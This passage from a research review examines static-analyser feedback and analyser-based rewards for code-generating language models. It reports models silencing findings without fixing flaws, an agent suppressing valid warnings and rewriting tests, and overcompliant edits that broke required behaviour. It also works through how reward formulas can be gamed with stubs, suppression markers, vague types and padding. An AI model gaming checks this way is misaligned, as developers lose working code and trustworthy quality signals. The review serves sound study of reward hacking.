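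| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 72B | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench, Qwen 72B | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 14B | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 72B | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure programs, close to the 4.5% recall that Habib and Pradel measured on human-written Java bugs. Even if the model repaired every flagged program, more than 94% of the insecure programs would remain insecure.

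A precision of 80% is also no better than chance if 81% of all working programs are insecure (first column), because picking working programs at random would give a precision of 81%. On BaxBench, DeepSeek's flagged applications were slightly less likely to be insecure than its working applications in general.

The high recall on RiskyPy is misleading for the same reason. The analysers flagged 89.6% of DeepSeek's working programs and caught 93.8% of the insecure ones, which is only slightly better than the 89.6% they would catch by flagging the same number at random. The judge rated between 39% and 52% of the flagged programs secure, so a model that acted on every finding would often rewrite code that had no vulnerability.

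### Analyser-clean programs and secure programs

The next table gives DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy. "Clean" means that neither Semgrep nor Bandit reported anything, and the last column shows how much text the model wrote relative to the unguided version.

| Method | Works | Works and is clean | Works and is secure | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 10.0% | 52.5% | 1.0× |
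| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 26.5% | 63.5% | 18.3× |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 8.2% | 44.7% | 24.1× |
| FDSP (Bandit) | 77.6% | 53.9% | 66.2% | 9.8× |
| FDSP (Semgrep) | 71.7% | 58.4% | 61.6% | 8.5× |
| Comment | 81.3% | 22.4% | 45.7% | 1.9× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% | 1.7× |

Both versions of FDSP, Comment and Steering significantly increased the share of working, clean programs for all three models. That makes 12 successes in 12 comparisons, with gains of 12 to 48 percentage points. But only 2 of the 12 comparisons showed a significant increase in working, secure programs. Both were for DeepSeek, which gained 13.7 points with FDSP (Bandit) and 11.9 with Steering. On the two Qwen models, the eight differences ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 0.5, and none was significant. (PromSec is not among the 12 comparisons. It did not increase the share of clean programs for any model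 on RiskyPy.)

The two measures diverge most clearly for Comment. It more than doubled DeepSeek's share of working, clean programs, but the share of working, secure programs fell by almost seven points. That fall was not significant.

Lunghi and colleagues suggest that guidance can sometimes make vulnerabilities less visible without removing them. False alarms probably explain more of the gap. Over half of DeepSeek's unguided programs worked and were secure, but only a tenth worked and were clean, so the model could raise the second figure much further by rewriting secure code into a form the analysers accept. RiskyPy's makers chose its tasks in a way that left unusually large room for such rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary tasks.

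The methods also made programs more secure but less likely to work. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's programs that the judge rated secure rose from 54% to 78%, while the share that worked fell by 14 percentage points.

Self-Refine gained 11 points for DeepSeek without an analyser, so much of the benefit came from having the model reconsider its code. Steering's main advantage is that it achieved a similar gain with less than a tenth of the text. The time saving was smaller, because running Semgrep after every line and restarting the model made steering 9.6 times slower than unguided writing, compared with 18 times slower for Self-Refine.

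On the other two benchmarks, no method significantly increased the share of working, secure programs for any model. On SecEvalPlus, where the analysers reported little, DeepSeek's share rose from 31.4% to 34.8% with Steering, but this could be chance. On BaxBench, every significant change was a decrease.

### What became of each finding

Lunghi and colleagues then examined every case in which a Semgrep rule interrupted Steering at least once. They compared the guided program with the unguided one for the same task and gave each case the first label in the table that applied. The figures are shares of each model's cases.

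| Label | Meaning | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | The rule still flags the final code, or the unguided program was already secure | 56.6% | 63.8% | 62.1% |
| Broke | The unguided program worked, but the guided one does not | 22.6% | 15.9% | 9.0% |
| Already broken | The unguided program did not work either | 11.3% | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Silenced | The finding is gone and the program works, but it is still insecure | 8.5% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
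| Solved | The finding is gone, and the program works and is secure | 0.9% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

A finding counts as "Silenced" if it disappears but the oracle still finds a flaw in the program, whether or not the model added a suppression marker. Because the oracle judges the whole program, a finding can be Silenced even if the model properly repaired its flaw, for example when the model fixes an injection but leaves an unrelated password in the code. The true share of findings that disappeared while their flaw remained may therefore be lower than the table shows, and the share that were solved higher.

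The results also varied by rule. The next table shows the share of cases that Steering solved minus the share it broke, in percentage points, for the six rules that interrupted at least one model ten or more times. A dash means the rule never interrupted that model.

| What the rule flags | Severity | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | Error | −6.1 | +3.0 | +28.3 |
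| Running a piece of text as code (`eval`) | Warning | −31.6 | −33.3 | +63.6 |
| Loading objects in the unsafe `pickle` format | Warning | −50.0 | −21.4 | +41.7 |
| Running a command through the system shell | Error | −27.8 | −4.2 | −2.2 |
| Requesting a web address computed at run time | Warning | – | – | −4.1 |
| A server that listens on all network addresses | Warning | −25.9 | −15.9 | −23.1 |

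Severity did not seem to predict whether guidance helped. Two of the six rules, the XML rule and the shell rule, have the higher severity, error. The XML rule was the only rule with a positive result on more than one model, while the shell rule had a negative result on all three.

The kind of repair appears to matter more. To satisfy the XML rule, a model only has to replace the standard parser with a safer one that works almost the same way. To remove `eval` from a calculator, it has to write code that interprets the formulas, and the Qwen models often removed the call without building a working replacement. DeepSeek usually managed it and gained more from the `eval` rule than from the XML rule. So an easy repair helped mostly the weaker models, and even their benefit was tiny, with Qwen2.5-72B solving nine XML cases and breaking six.

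Six rules are too few to establish what makes guidance work. Only 11 of the study's 225 Semgrep rules interrupted Steering, and many cases came from repeated runs of the same task.

### Findings that contradict the task

The server rule harmed results for every model. BaxBench's task descriptions require each application to listen on `0.0.0.0`, which means all of the machine's network addresses, because the tests connect from outside. Semgrep flags this setting because it can expose a server to strangers. Although the prompt included an instruction to put the task first, the models removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the application written without guidance had worked. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. Human programmers, by contrast, tend to ignore false alarms, which leaves working code intact.

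A server that accepts connections only from its own machine also looks safer than it is, because the benchmark's attacks cannot reach it. With Steering, attacks breached 22% of DeepSeek's applications, down from 32%. But the share that worked fell from 66% to 48%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 39% to 29%. FDSP with Bandit changed the same setting. No attack on its applications succeeded for any model, but at most 2.4% of the applications worked.

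The "Broke" label misses much of this damage. The labels apply in order, so a program that was secure before guidance and useless afterwards counts as "Did nothing". Over three runs of BaxBench, DeepSeek produced about 45 fewer working applications with Steering, but only 18 of its cases for the server rule are labelled "Broke".

Models do not always overcomply. Many RiskyPy tasks require a program to request a web address that the user supplies, and DeepSeek kept this behaviour in 53% of the cases where Semgrep flagged it. Telling the model to put the task first was not enough, so Lunghi and colleagues recommend that developers remove findings that conflict with the task before passing the rest to the model. Somebody has to compare each rule with the program's purpose to do this.

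The study has other limits. All its tasks are single Python files, and its models had no tools for running code or exploring a project. A coding agent that tried to start the server might notice the mistake. The study also had no group whose prompt simply asked for secure code. Steering's recommendations contained more information than Semgrep's messages, so Steering's results overstate what the findings alone can do. DeepSeek differs from the Qwen models in age and maker as well as size, and any of these could explain why it did better.

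### Feedback compared with extra attempts

A loop might also succeed because it uses the model several times. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, tested this explanation with four models, including Claude Opus 5.5. In his analyser loop, the model received up to three findings per round from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, with security findings first. The loop kept a revision only if it reduced the findings and still passed the example tests in the prompt.

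Kadam compared the loop with a simpler method that used the same number of model calls. In the simpler method, the model wrote four separate programs. A script discarded those that failed the example tests and chose the remaining program with the lowest count of findings, weighted by importance. The table shows the results for one of the models, Google's Gemma 4 31B.

| | One attempt | Best of four | Analyser loop |
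|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a security finding | 44.8% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| BaxBench applications that work and resist attack | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.4% |
| Maintainability findings per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 |
| Maintainability rating from a language model (1–5) | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Correct on HumanEval+ | 96.1% | 94.0% | 86.1% |
| Correct on new contest problems | 27.7% | 29.1% | 28.5% |

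The loop removed 61% to 65% of both security and maintainability findings on all four models. On BaxBench, it gave Gemma a real improvement over a single attempt, a more encouraging result than Lunghi and colleagues found there. But choosing the best of four programs improved security just as much. The two methods did not differ clearly for any of the four models on BaxBench or on a second benchmark that tests function and security together.

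Claude Opus 5.5 rated the loop's programs less maintainable than the best-of-four programs for all four models, and a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, did the same for three of them. Two human raters saw no clear difference between the methods. Removing half of the remaining findings therefore brought no improvement that the human raters or the model judges detected, but the evidence doesn't show that the loop made code harder to maintain.

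The effect on correctness is also uncertain. On HumanEval+, an extended version of the HumanEval benchmark, three of the four models scored 5 to 10 points lower with the loop than with a single attempt, even though each revision had to pass the example tests. Kadam suggests that the models may have seen HumanEval+ in training, or that scores near 96% had little room to rise. On contest problems that appeared after the models' training, there was no clear loss, but the results are too imprecise to exclude a loss of less than about six points.

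Kadam's paper also reviews 124 studies of feedback from tools. Ninety-four measured whether the code remained correct, but only 12 measured a quality that the feedback did not target. He found that feedback loops usually preserved correctness when a revision had to pass a test before the loop accepted it. In one such study, by Blyth and colleagues, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45% to 13% over ten rounds, while the share that passed their tests rose from 37% to 47%.

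An analyser alone is a poor substitute for those tests. Kadam describes an experiment on repeated revision in which hidden security losses rose from 12.5% to 20.8% after the researchers added a static-analysis check. The check's rules did not detect when the model removed code that had protected the program.

### Deciding first whether a warning is real

Models might do less damage if they could reject a finding. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an agent that decides whether to do so before it changes any code. The agent works on one SonarQube warning at a time in an existing Java project. It reads the rule's documentation, the flagged code and other places in the project that use the same code. It then considers whether the rule applies, whether the programmer may have violated it deliberately, and whether a repair would break anything.

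If the agent considers the warning real, it edits the code, in several files if necessary. If not, it adds a suppression marker, usually `NOSONAR`. A separate program then checks that the project builds, that the warning is gone and no new ones have appeared, and that the tests pass. If a check fails, the agent sees the error and tries again.

In one project, SonarQube reported that a method passed two arguments in the wrong order. The agent found that the order was deliberate, because the method tested whether one version was newer than another by calling the opposite test with the versions swapped. It therefore suppressed the warning. Reordering the arguments would have made the program give wrong answers.

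In another project, the agent accepted a warning about archive files, which an attacker can design to expand enormously. It added limits on file size and compression. Two tests then failed because one limit was too strict for legitimate files, so the agent relaxed it.

Joos and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 warnings from 106 projects, using the inexpensive model GPT-4.1 mini. About 88% of the warnings were code smells. The agent classified 696 warnings as real and 304 as false alarms, and 968 of its changes passed all the checks. Its success rate on the warnings it classified as real was 96%. CORE, an earlier tool that also uses a language model but doesn't first check whether a warning is real, achieved 76% on the same warnings with the same model.

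One of the researchers then inspected the results for 291 warnings, one for each rule in the sample, and discussed unclear cases with the others. The agent had handled 251 of the 291 warnings correctly (86%).

| Agent's decision | Inspected | Decision correct | Change correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, so repair | 191 | 186 | 170 |
| False alarm, so suppress | 100 | 81 | 81 |

Nearly a fifth of the inspected suppressions hid a valid warning. This share may differ in everyday use, since the inspection weighted rare and common rules equally. All but one of the 304 suppressions passed the automatic checks. Those checks could hardly have caught the mistakes, because a `NOSONAR` comment does not break the build or change test results, and it removes the warning by design.

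Joos and colleagues consider a wrong suppression less harmful than a wrong repair because a suppression does not change the program's behaviour. That is true at first, but SonarQube will not report the problem again while the suppression marker remains.

The researchers measured the value of each check by leaving some out. Without the tests, the agent would have submitted nine changes that the full set of checks rejects. Without the tests and the SonarQube check, it would have submitted 123 such changes, and with no checks, 249. The tests can catch errors only in behaviour that they cover, which limits how many changes they can reject. The agent can also edit the tests. After one repair changed how a program ended its lines of output, a test failed, and the agent rewrote it. The agent was right, because the test had wrongly assumed one operating system's line endings while imitating another's.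 But if an agent rewrites a correct test, that test is no longer an independent check on the repair.

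## What the reward formulas favour: a worked analysis

When static-analysis findings are used as a training reward instead of feedback, anyone can use the published formula to work out which of two programs scores higher, without training a model. This shows which programs the reward favours, but not what a model will learn, which also depends on the programs it happens to write during training.

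### A formula with severity weights

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built a Python library that runs Pylint, Bandit, mypy and other checks and gives every finding one of five severities. Each info finding adds 0.5 to a total called W, each low finding 1, each medium finding 2.5, each high finding 5 and each critical finding 10. Then:

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

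reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

Format is 1 if the model puts its answer in a single well-formed code block, and correctness is the share of unit tests the program passes. The table gives the reward for well-formatted programs with at most one finding.

| Only finding | W | Quality | Reward if all tests pass | Reward if no test passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
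| Info | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.533 |
| Low | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.450 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 0.286 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| High | 5 | 0.167 | 0.583 | 0.283 |
| Critical | 10 | 0.091 | 0.545 | 0.245 |

A clean program that fails every test earns 0.70, while a program that passes every test but has one medium finding earns 0.643. The correct program earns more only when W is below 1.5. At W = 1.5, the two tie, because the correct program earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/2.5 = 0.70. Three info findings are enough to reach that value.

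The formula also weighs findings against tests. A lone info finding lowers the score by 0.167, as much as failing 56% of the tests. Suppose a feature accounts for one test in ten, and its code adds one info finding to an otherwise clean program. Including the feature adds 0.03 for the test and subtracts 0.167 for the finding, so the program scores higher without it.

These figures assume that all findings go into a single W, as the formula implies. But Robeyns and Aitchison also call the quality reward an "average score". If they scored maintainability, security, performance and reliability separately and averaged the four, one finding could lower the quality reward by at most a quarter. A correct program with one finding would then earn at least 0.875, more than a clean program that fails its tests. The order would reverse only if the correct program had serious findings in several categories.

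### Severe findings and trivial ones

The quality score falls steeply with the first findings and then flattens. Removing one of two critical findings raises a program's quality from 0.048 to 0.091, a gain of 0.043. Removing a program's only finding, if it is an info finding, raises quality from 0.667 to 1, a gain of 0.333. The gain from removing the info finding is almost eight times as large, although a critical finding has 20 times the weight.

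Within one program, however, fixing the critical finding still raises the reward more. With one critical and one info finding, W is 10.5 and quality is 0.087. Removing the critical finding adds 0.580, while removing the info finding adds 0.004. The distortion arises between programs, because minor fixes to nearly clean code can add a lot of reward, while the first repairs to very bad code add almost none. In a program with ten critical findings, fixing one adds only 0.001.

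### How GRPO uses the reward

Robeyns and Aitchison trained their models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm set out in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several programs for the same task, and the algorithm scores each one against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows an example with a group of four programs. In the last column, a clean and correct program replaces the worst one.

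| Program | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, fails every test | 0.700 | +0.91 | −0.11 |
| Correct, one medium finding | 0.643 | +0.54 | −0.40 |
| Correct, one critical finding | 0.545 | −0.08 | −0.90 |
| Fails every test, one medium finding | 0.343 | −1.37 | +1.42 (the clean, correct program) |

In the original group, training most strongly encourages the clean program that does not work, and slightly discourages a working program with a critical finding. Once the group contains a clean and correct program, it gets nearly all the encouragement. The incentive to give up correctness is therefore strongest on tasks where the model rarely writes a clean and correct program.

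Dividing by the standard deviation can also erase differences in severity. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a group of two, rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2: −0.71 and +0.71. The same happens in a larger group, such as four correct programs that differ only in their findings. If three have one info finding each and the fourth is clean, the advantages are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +1.5. If three have two critical findings each and the fourth has one, the advantages are the same, although the gap in reward is much smaller. The steepness of the quality formula therefore matters mainly when programs in a group also differ in other ways, such as the number of tests they pass.

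### A yes-or-no quality reward

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler formula in its method, REAL. A program's quality score is 1 if the detector reports nothing and 0 otherwise. The detector looks for security flaws in some tasks and uses mypy to check maintainability in others. The reward is the average of the quality score and the share of tests passed, or −1 if the program does not run, for example because of a syntax error.

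A clean program that fails every test earns 0.5, the same as a flagged program that passes them all. If the clean program passes even one test, it scores higher. The general formula allows a quality weight below one half, but a clean program that fails some tests can still outscore a flagged one that passes them all. At a weight of 0.4, it does so if it passes more than a third of the tests.

The reward does not depend on severity. A program loses 0.5 whether it has one missing type annotation or a dozen type errors, and removing eleven of twelve findings earns nothing. A false alarm lowers the reward by the same amount. Yao and colleagues deliberately prioritised catching flaws over avoiding false alarms in their security detector, so some correct and secure programs will lose half their reward.

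The penalty for code that does not run also encourages caution. Suppose a stub, a clean function that always returns the same value, is guaranteed a reward of 0.5, while an ambitious solution earns 1 if it works and −1 if it crashes. If the ambitious solution works with probability p, its average reward is 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.5 only when p is above 0.75. Robeyns and Aitchison's formula has no such penalty, so a clean program that crashes on every test still earns 0.70.

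Partial credit for failed programs can favour stubs even more. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives a weight of 0.6 to a functional score and 0.4 to a security score based on Bandit. A program that runs and prints anything gets 0.6 of the functional score. One line that prints a zero would therefore earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 without passing a test. A correct program earns less than that if Bandit's findings reduce its security score below 0.4.

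Sijwali and Saha had a good reason to give partial credit. In their benchmark of competitive-programming tasks, the strongest of three models passed all the tests for only 14.3% of the problems. If only full success counted, most programs would receive zero reward, and a nearly correct program would score the same as a nonsensical one.

### The same programs under other formulas

The next table compares both formulas with three alternatives. Each program has 20 statements except the last, which has extra statements that do nothing and trigger no findings. In the Pylint column, a medium finding is a warning and a critical finding is an error. In the last column, the model is editing a file that already contained the medium finding.

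| Program | Robeyns and Aitchison | Yao and colleagues | Pylint score / 10 | Quality counts only if all tests pass | (Fixed − new) / original findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clean | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Correct, one medium finding | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Correct, one critical finding | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Clean, fails every test | 0.70 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1 |
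| Fails every test, one medium finding | 0.34 | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Correct, one critical finding, padded to 100 statements | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0 |

#### Findings per statement

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, divide Pylint's overall score by ten and use it as a reward for any program that parses. A Pylint configuration file from the Swiss research institute PSI contains the formula:

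score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactoring suggestions + convention findings) / statements

Padding a program with harmless statements raises its score by diluting the findings. A program of 20 statements with one error scores 7.5, but with 80 more harmless statements it scores 9.5. Robeyns and Aitchison's formula creates the opposite incentive, because extra code can add findings but never dilute them. Ouyang and colleagues limited each program to 256 tokens, which leaves little room for padding. According to Pylint's documentation, users can replace the formula, so a trainer could instead divide by a fixed length for each task.

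#### Quality only for correct programs

Liu and colleagues describe making one reward conditional on another, which is often called gating. The column in the table applies gating to Robeyns and Aitchison's formula by setting quality to zero unless the program passes every test. Every program that passes them all then earns at least 0.50, and every other program earns less. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) gives Posterior-GRPO as an example of gating, because it adds a reward for human or model preferences only after a program has run successfully.

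Changing the weights is a less reliable way to put correctness first than gating. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. The models quickly maximised the length reward because it was easier, and halving its weight barely changed how often answers were too long. Gating the length reward raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult contest, from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with their own algorithm. But the share of overlong answers also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% and from 0.2% to 12.3% respectively. Gating an analyser reward might similarly leave more findings in the code.

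Gating also removes the quality signal on hard tasks. At the 14.3% success rate in Sijwali and Saha's benchmark, at least 54% of groups of four would contain no fully correct program. If all four programs fail every test and two are clean, then without a gate the clean ones get an advantage of +0.87 and the others −0.87, so training encourages only cleanliness. With a gate, all four get the same reward, so the group contributes nothing to training. This is probably better than rewarding cleanliness alone, but it wastes much of the computation. Choosing easier tasks can reduce the waste, as can giving credit for each test passed, which the formula in the table does.

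#### Scoring only the change

An agent that edits an existing file should not lose reward for findings that were already there. *LintEval* (2026), a benchmark for cleaning up files, subtracts the number of new findings from the number fixed and divides by the original number. It matches findings by rule and message and ignores line numbers, so a finding does not count as new when its code has merely moved.

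As the table shows, this score on its own rates deleting a flagged feature as highly as repairing it. *LintEval* therefore counts only files that still work. Because it excludes broken files instead of giving them zero, a model could improve its score by breaking the files that are hardest to clean. The score is informative only alongside the share of files that still work. It also ignores severity, so replacing a medium finding with a critical one counts as no change.

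When this kind of score becomes a reward, it must subtract new findings. Otherwise, an agent could earn unlimited reward by creating errors and fixing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which the reward is 0.5 times the drop in the number of type-checker error messages. A fall from five messages to two adds 1.5, and a rise from two to five subtracts 1.5. Over a whole session, this part of the reward depends only on the first and last counts. In the paper, it supplements a measure of whether the agent completed the task.

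### Cheap routes to a high score

We assume that the tests for `show_user`, the function with the SQL injection flaw, check only ordinary names and that the analyser gives the flaw medium severity. Under Robeyns and Aitchison's formula, the vulnerable version earns 0.643. Repairing the flaw with a query parameter earns 1.0, and so does hiding it with `# nosec` if the analyser obeys the marker. A version that never queries the database and returns nothing earns 0.70.

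A model can also remove warnings by declaring vaguer types. Yao and colleagues show a temperature converter that declares the temperature as a string and then does arithmetic with it. Mypy reports the error. The proper fix is to declare the temperature as a number. Declaring the temperature and the result as `Any` also silences mypy, but the function still crashes if someone passes it a string.

Writing less code also usually reduces the number of findings, unless the formula divides by code length. At the extreme, the program does almost nothing. Kadam lists trivial code among the ways models have gamed a single automated quality signal.

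Gating blocks the routes that break tested behaviour, such as stubs and missing features, but not suppression markers or `Any`, because the program still passes its tests. A trainer can remove markers before scoring and reject programs that use `Any`. Neither measure helps with flaws the analyser cannot detect. A program whose `show_user` lets any visitor read any patient's record can still get full marks under every formula in the table.

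Training can reinforce a shortcut such as `# nosec` only if it appears in some of the sampled programs. A model that has learned from human code will probably produce query parameters much more often than `# nosec` markers, so training may reinforce the real repair instead. Robeyns and Aitchison, like Yao and colleagues, also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which discourages extreme strategies.

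Exploitable formulas have produced mixed results. The Pylint reward gives full marks to a stub with no flagged issues, yet one of Ouyang and colleagues' models solved more problems after training on this reward than after training on test results. But *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a small model whose reward from REAL's analyser kept rising while the share of its programs that were both working and secure eventually fell.

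### Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, all of which are relevant to analyser rewards to some degree.

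Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect measure. Selecting programs with high scores also selects programs whose scores are too high by luck, such as those with flaws the analyser missed. The simple model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds random error to a true goal. Normally distributed errors do little harm in this model, but if very large errors are common enough, the highest scorers can be worse than programs with slightly lower scores. Analyser rewards have a fixed maximum, so the model does not fit them exactly, but a perfect quality score for a stub is a very large error.

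Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to cases unlike those where people observed the original relationship. Any link between findings and faults in the Apache projects comes from programs that people wrote to do a job, so it gives little guidance about programs that a training algorithm selected for having no findings.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it was supposed to indicate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, rewarding length produces longer answers that are no more informative. Moving a closing bracket to satisfy a SonarQube rule is a similar case.

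Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from those of the person who chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect, named after a story in which colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras for the money. An agent that creates errors in order to fix them would be doing the same thing, and a model that learns to add suppression markers would be doing something similar. Neither behaviour requires a plan to deceive the trainer, since the reward alone can reinforce it. A model that knew how the trainer measured its code and manipulated the score for its own purposes would be a more serious case, but these formulas don't show whether training would produce one.

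## Training models on analyser rewards: what the experiments found

Several groups have trained models, mostly small ones, on analyser rewards. Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues ran one of the first experiments, which appeared in 2023 and is described in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2024). They trained OpenAI's Codex to write unit tests, short programs that each check one function, for C# methods from 82 open-source projects.

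The analyser examined each test's syntax tree. In the simplest version of the reward, a test with a syntax error earned −1, a valid test with a chosen property earned 1, and any other valid test earned 0. One property was the presence of an assertion, a statement that compares the code's result with the expected one. In the best training run, the share of tests with an assertion rose by 23 percentage points to 96.5%, and the share that called the method they were supposed to test rose by 18 points to 90.8%.

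In early runs, the model wrote empty tests or repeated the same assertions and comments. Steenhoek and colleagues prevented this mainly by fine-tuning the model on good examples before reinforcement learning. They graded the results with the same analyser, although a test can contain an assertion and still be unable to find a bug, for example if it only asserts that 1 equals 1. They left it to later work to check whether the tests compiled, passed or covered much of the code.

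### Rewarding tests, clean reports or both

The most informative experiment on analyser rewards for ordinary code is REAL, because it tested each part of the reward alone. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of Python tasks. SecCodePLT+ (655 training tasks and 164 test tasks) and SafeSQL (339 and 85) concern security, while APPS+ (2,038 and 519) contains algorithmic problems.

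For the security tasks, Yao and colleagues wrote their own detector, which covers 18 types of weakness. It first rewrites a program so that each variable is assigned only once, which makes values easy to trace. Like CodeQL, it then traces data from user input to dangerous operations and reports any path with no recognised safeguard. The detector accounts for the order of statements but not for where a function is called from, which Yao and colleagues consider enough for short programs. For APPS+, mypy reports missing annotations and mismatched types.

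In early runs on another benchmark, the researchers based the reward only on a clean report, and the model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. The researchers therefore added tests to the reward, and later measured what each part contributed. Each cell of the table gives three percentages: programs that passed all their tests, programs on which the detector or mypy reported nothing, and programs that met both conditions.

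| Reward in training | APPS+, 0.5B model | APPS+, 7B model | SafeSQL, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.7 / 21.8 / 5.0 | 59.0 / 15.8 / 10.8 | 64.7 / 88.2 / 58.8 |
| Tests only | 25.0 / 17.3 / 7.5 | 66.7 / 15.0 / 12.1 | 87.1 / 5.9 / 3.5 |
| Clean report only | 4.4 / 99.8 / 4.4 | 56.5 / 94.4 / 54.1 | 63.5 / 100 / 63.5 |
| Both | 30.6 / 95.6 / 29.1 | 66.7 / 92.3 / 62.0 | 85.9 / 100 / 85.9 |

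When the 0.5B model was trained on APPS+ with a reward only for clean analyser reports, 518 of its 519 test programs were clean, but the number that worked fell from 102 to 23. That is a drop of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 for the 3B model and 2.5 for the 7B model under the same reward. The 7B model could already solve most of the problems, so it often only had to tidy a working program, whereas the 0.5B model seldom had one to tidy.

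For the 7B model on APPS+, the clean-report reward alone produced most of the improvement in the last figure, from 10.8% to 54.1%. Much of this gain probably came from type annotations. Mypy flagged functions without them, programmers often leave them out of short solutions, and adding them is routine. Fine-tuning the 7B model on annotated solutions, without any reward, taught the same habit almost as well. After this training, 86.9% of its programs were clean, though fewer of them worked than after reinforcement learning. Just asking the model for maintainable code raised the clean share only to 23.1%.

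Training on tests alone had a worse effect on SafeSQL. Before training, 75 of the 7B model's 85 programs passed the injection check, and afterwards only 5 did. The two smaller models' pass rates also fell below 9%. The tests check whether a query returns the right rows, so training rewarded queries that paste in the user's text as much as queries that pass it separately. That does not explain why injection became so common. Perhaps pasting the text left the models fewer ways to make a mistake that the tests would catch.

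The combined reward gave the highest share of clean, working programs for every model size and task set in this comparison. On SafeSQL, it also seems to have taught a real fix for unsafe queries. At the start of training, the 0.5B model's solution to one task pasted values into the query text and used "and" where the instructions called for "or". Later it passed the values as parameters but still had the wrong logic, and by the end it had corrected the logic too. The clean-report part of the reward levelled off earlier than the test part, which would fit with the safe form of a query being easier to learn than the correct logic for each task.

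### Results graded by the training detector

The same detector and mypy checks that supplied the reward also produced the figures for clean programs. A score of 100% on SafeSQL means only that the analyser found no problems in any of the 85 programs. The functional tests do not depend on the detector, so the evidence for the gains in working programs is stronger.

Both security sets come with tests that check for unsafe behaviour, and Yao and colleagues used these tests as an alternative reward. On SecCodePLT+, the detector passed 82.9% of programs from the 7B model trained on its verdicts and 47.0% from the one trained on the safety tests. This comparison favours the first model, because the second had never trained on the detector's verdicts. Running both models' programs through the safety tests as well would have been fairer. The detector-trained model also passed more functional tests,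 75.6% against 63.4%, and this advantage cannot come from the choice of security measure.

Another result suggests the detector may raise many false alarms. When models of three sizes were fine-tuned on SecCodePLT+'s own safe solutions, 87% to 89% of their programs worked, but only about 51% passed the detector at each size. Either the models copied the safe solutions without learning what made them safe, or the detector rejects many programs that resemble them. In the second case, part of REAL's advantage would come from writing secure code in a form the detector accepts, as happened with much of the feedback on RiskyPy.

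*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* gives a further reason for caution. In its experiment, the rewards from REAL's analyser rose, but the code eventually got worse. This does not show that the same happened to Yao and colleagues' models, but readers could not tell from their figures if it had.

### What people preferred

Robeyns and Aitchison checked their results with human judges as well as tests. They considered HumanEval and similar benchmarks too simple to reveal flaws such as careless handling of passwords, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 200 Python problems, each with starter code, a good solution and tests. Their library also ran Radon, Vulture (which finds unused code) and new rules, such as one against infinite loops.

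Each of three small models was trained twice, once with the quality reward and once without it. The table gives their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, on problems they had not seen in training.

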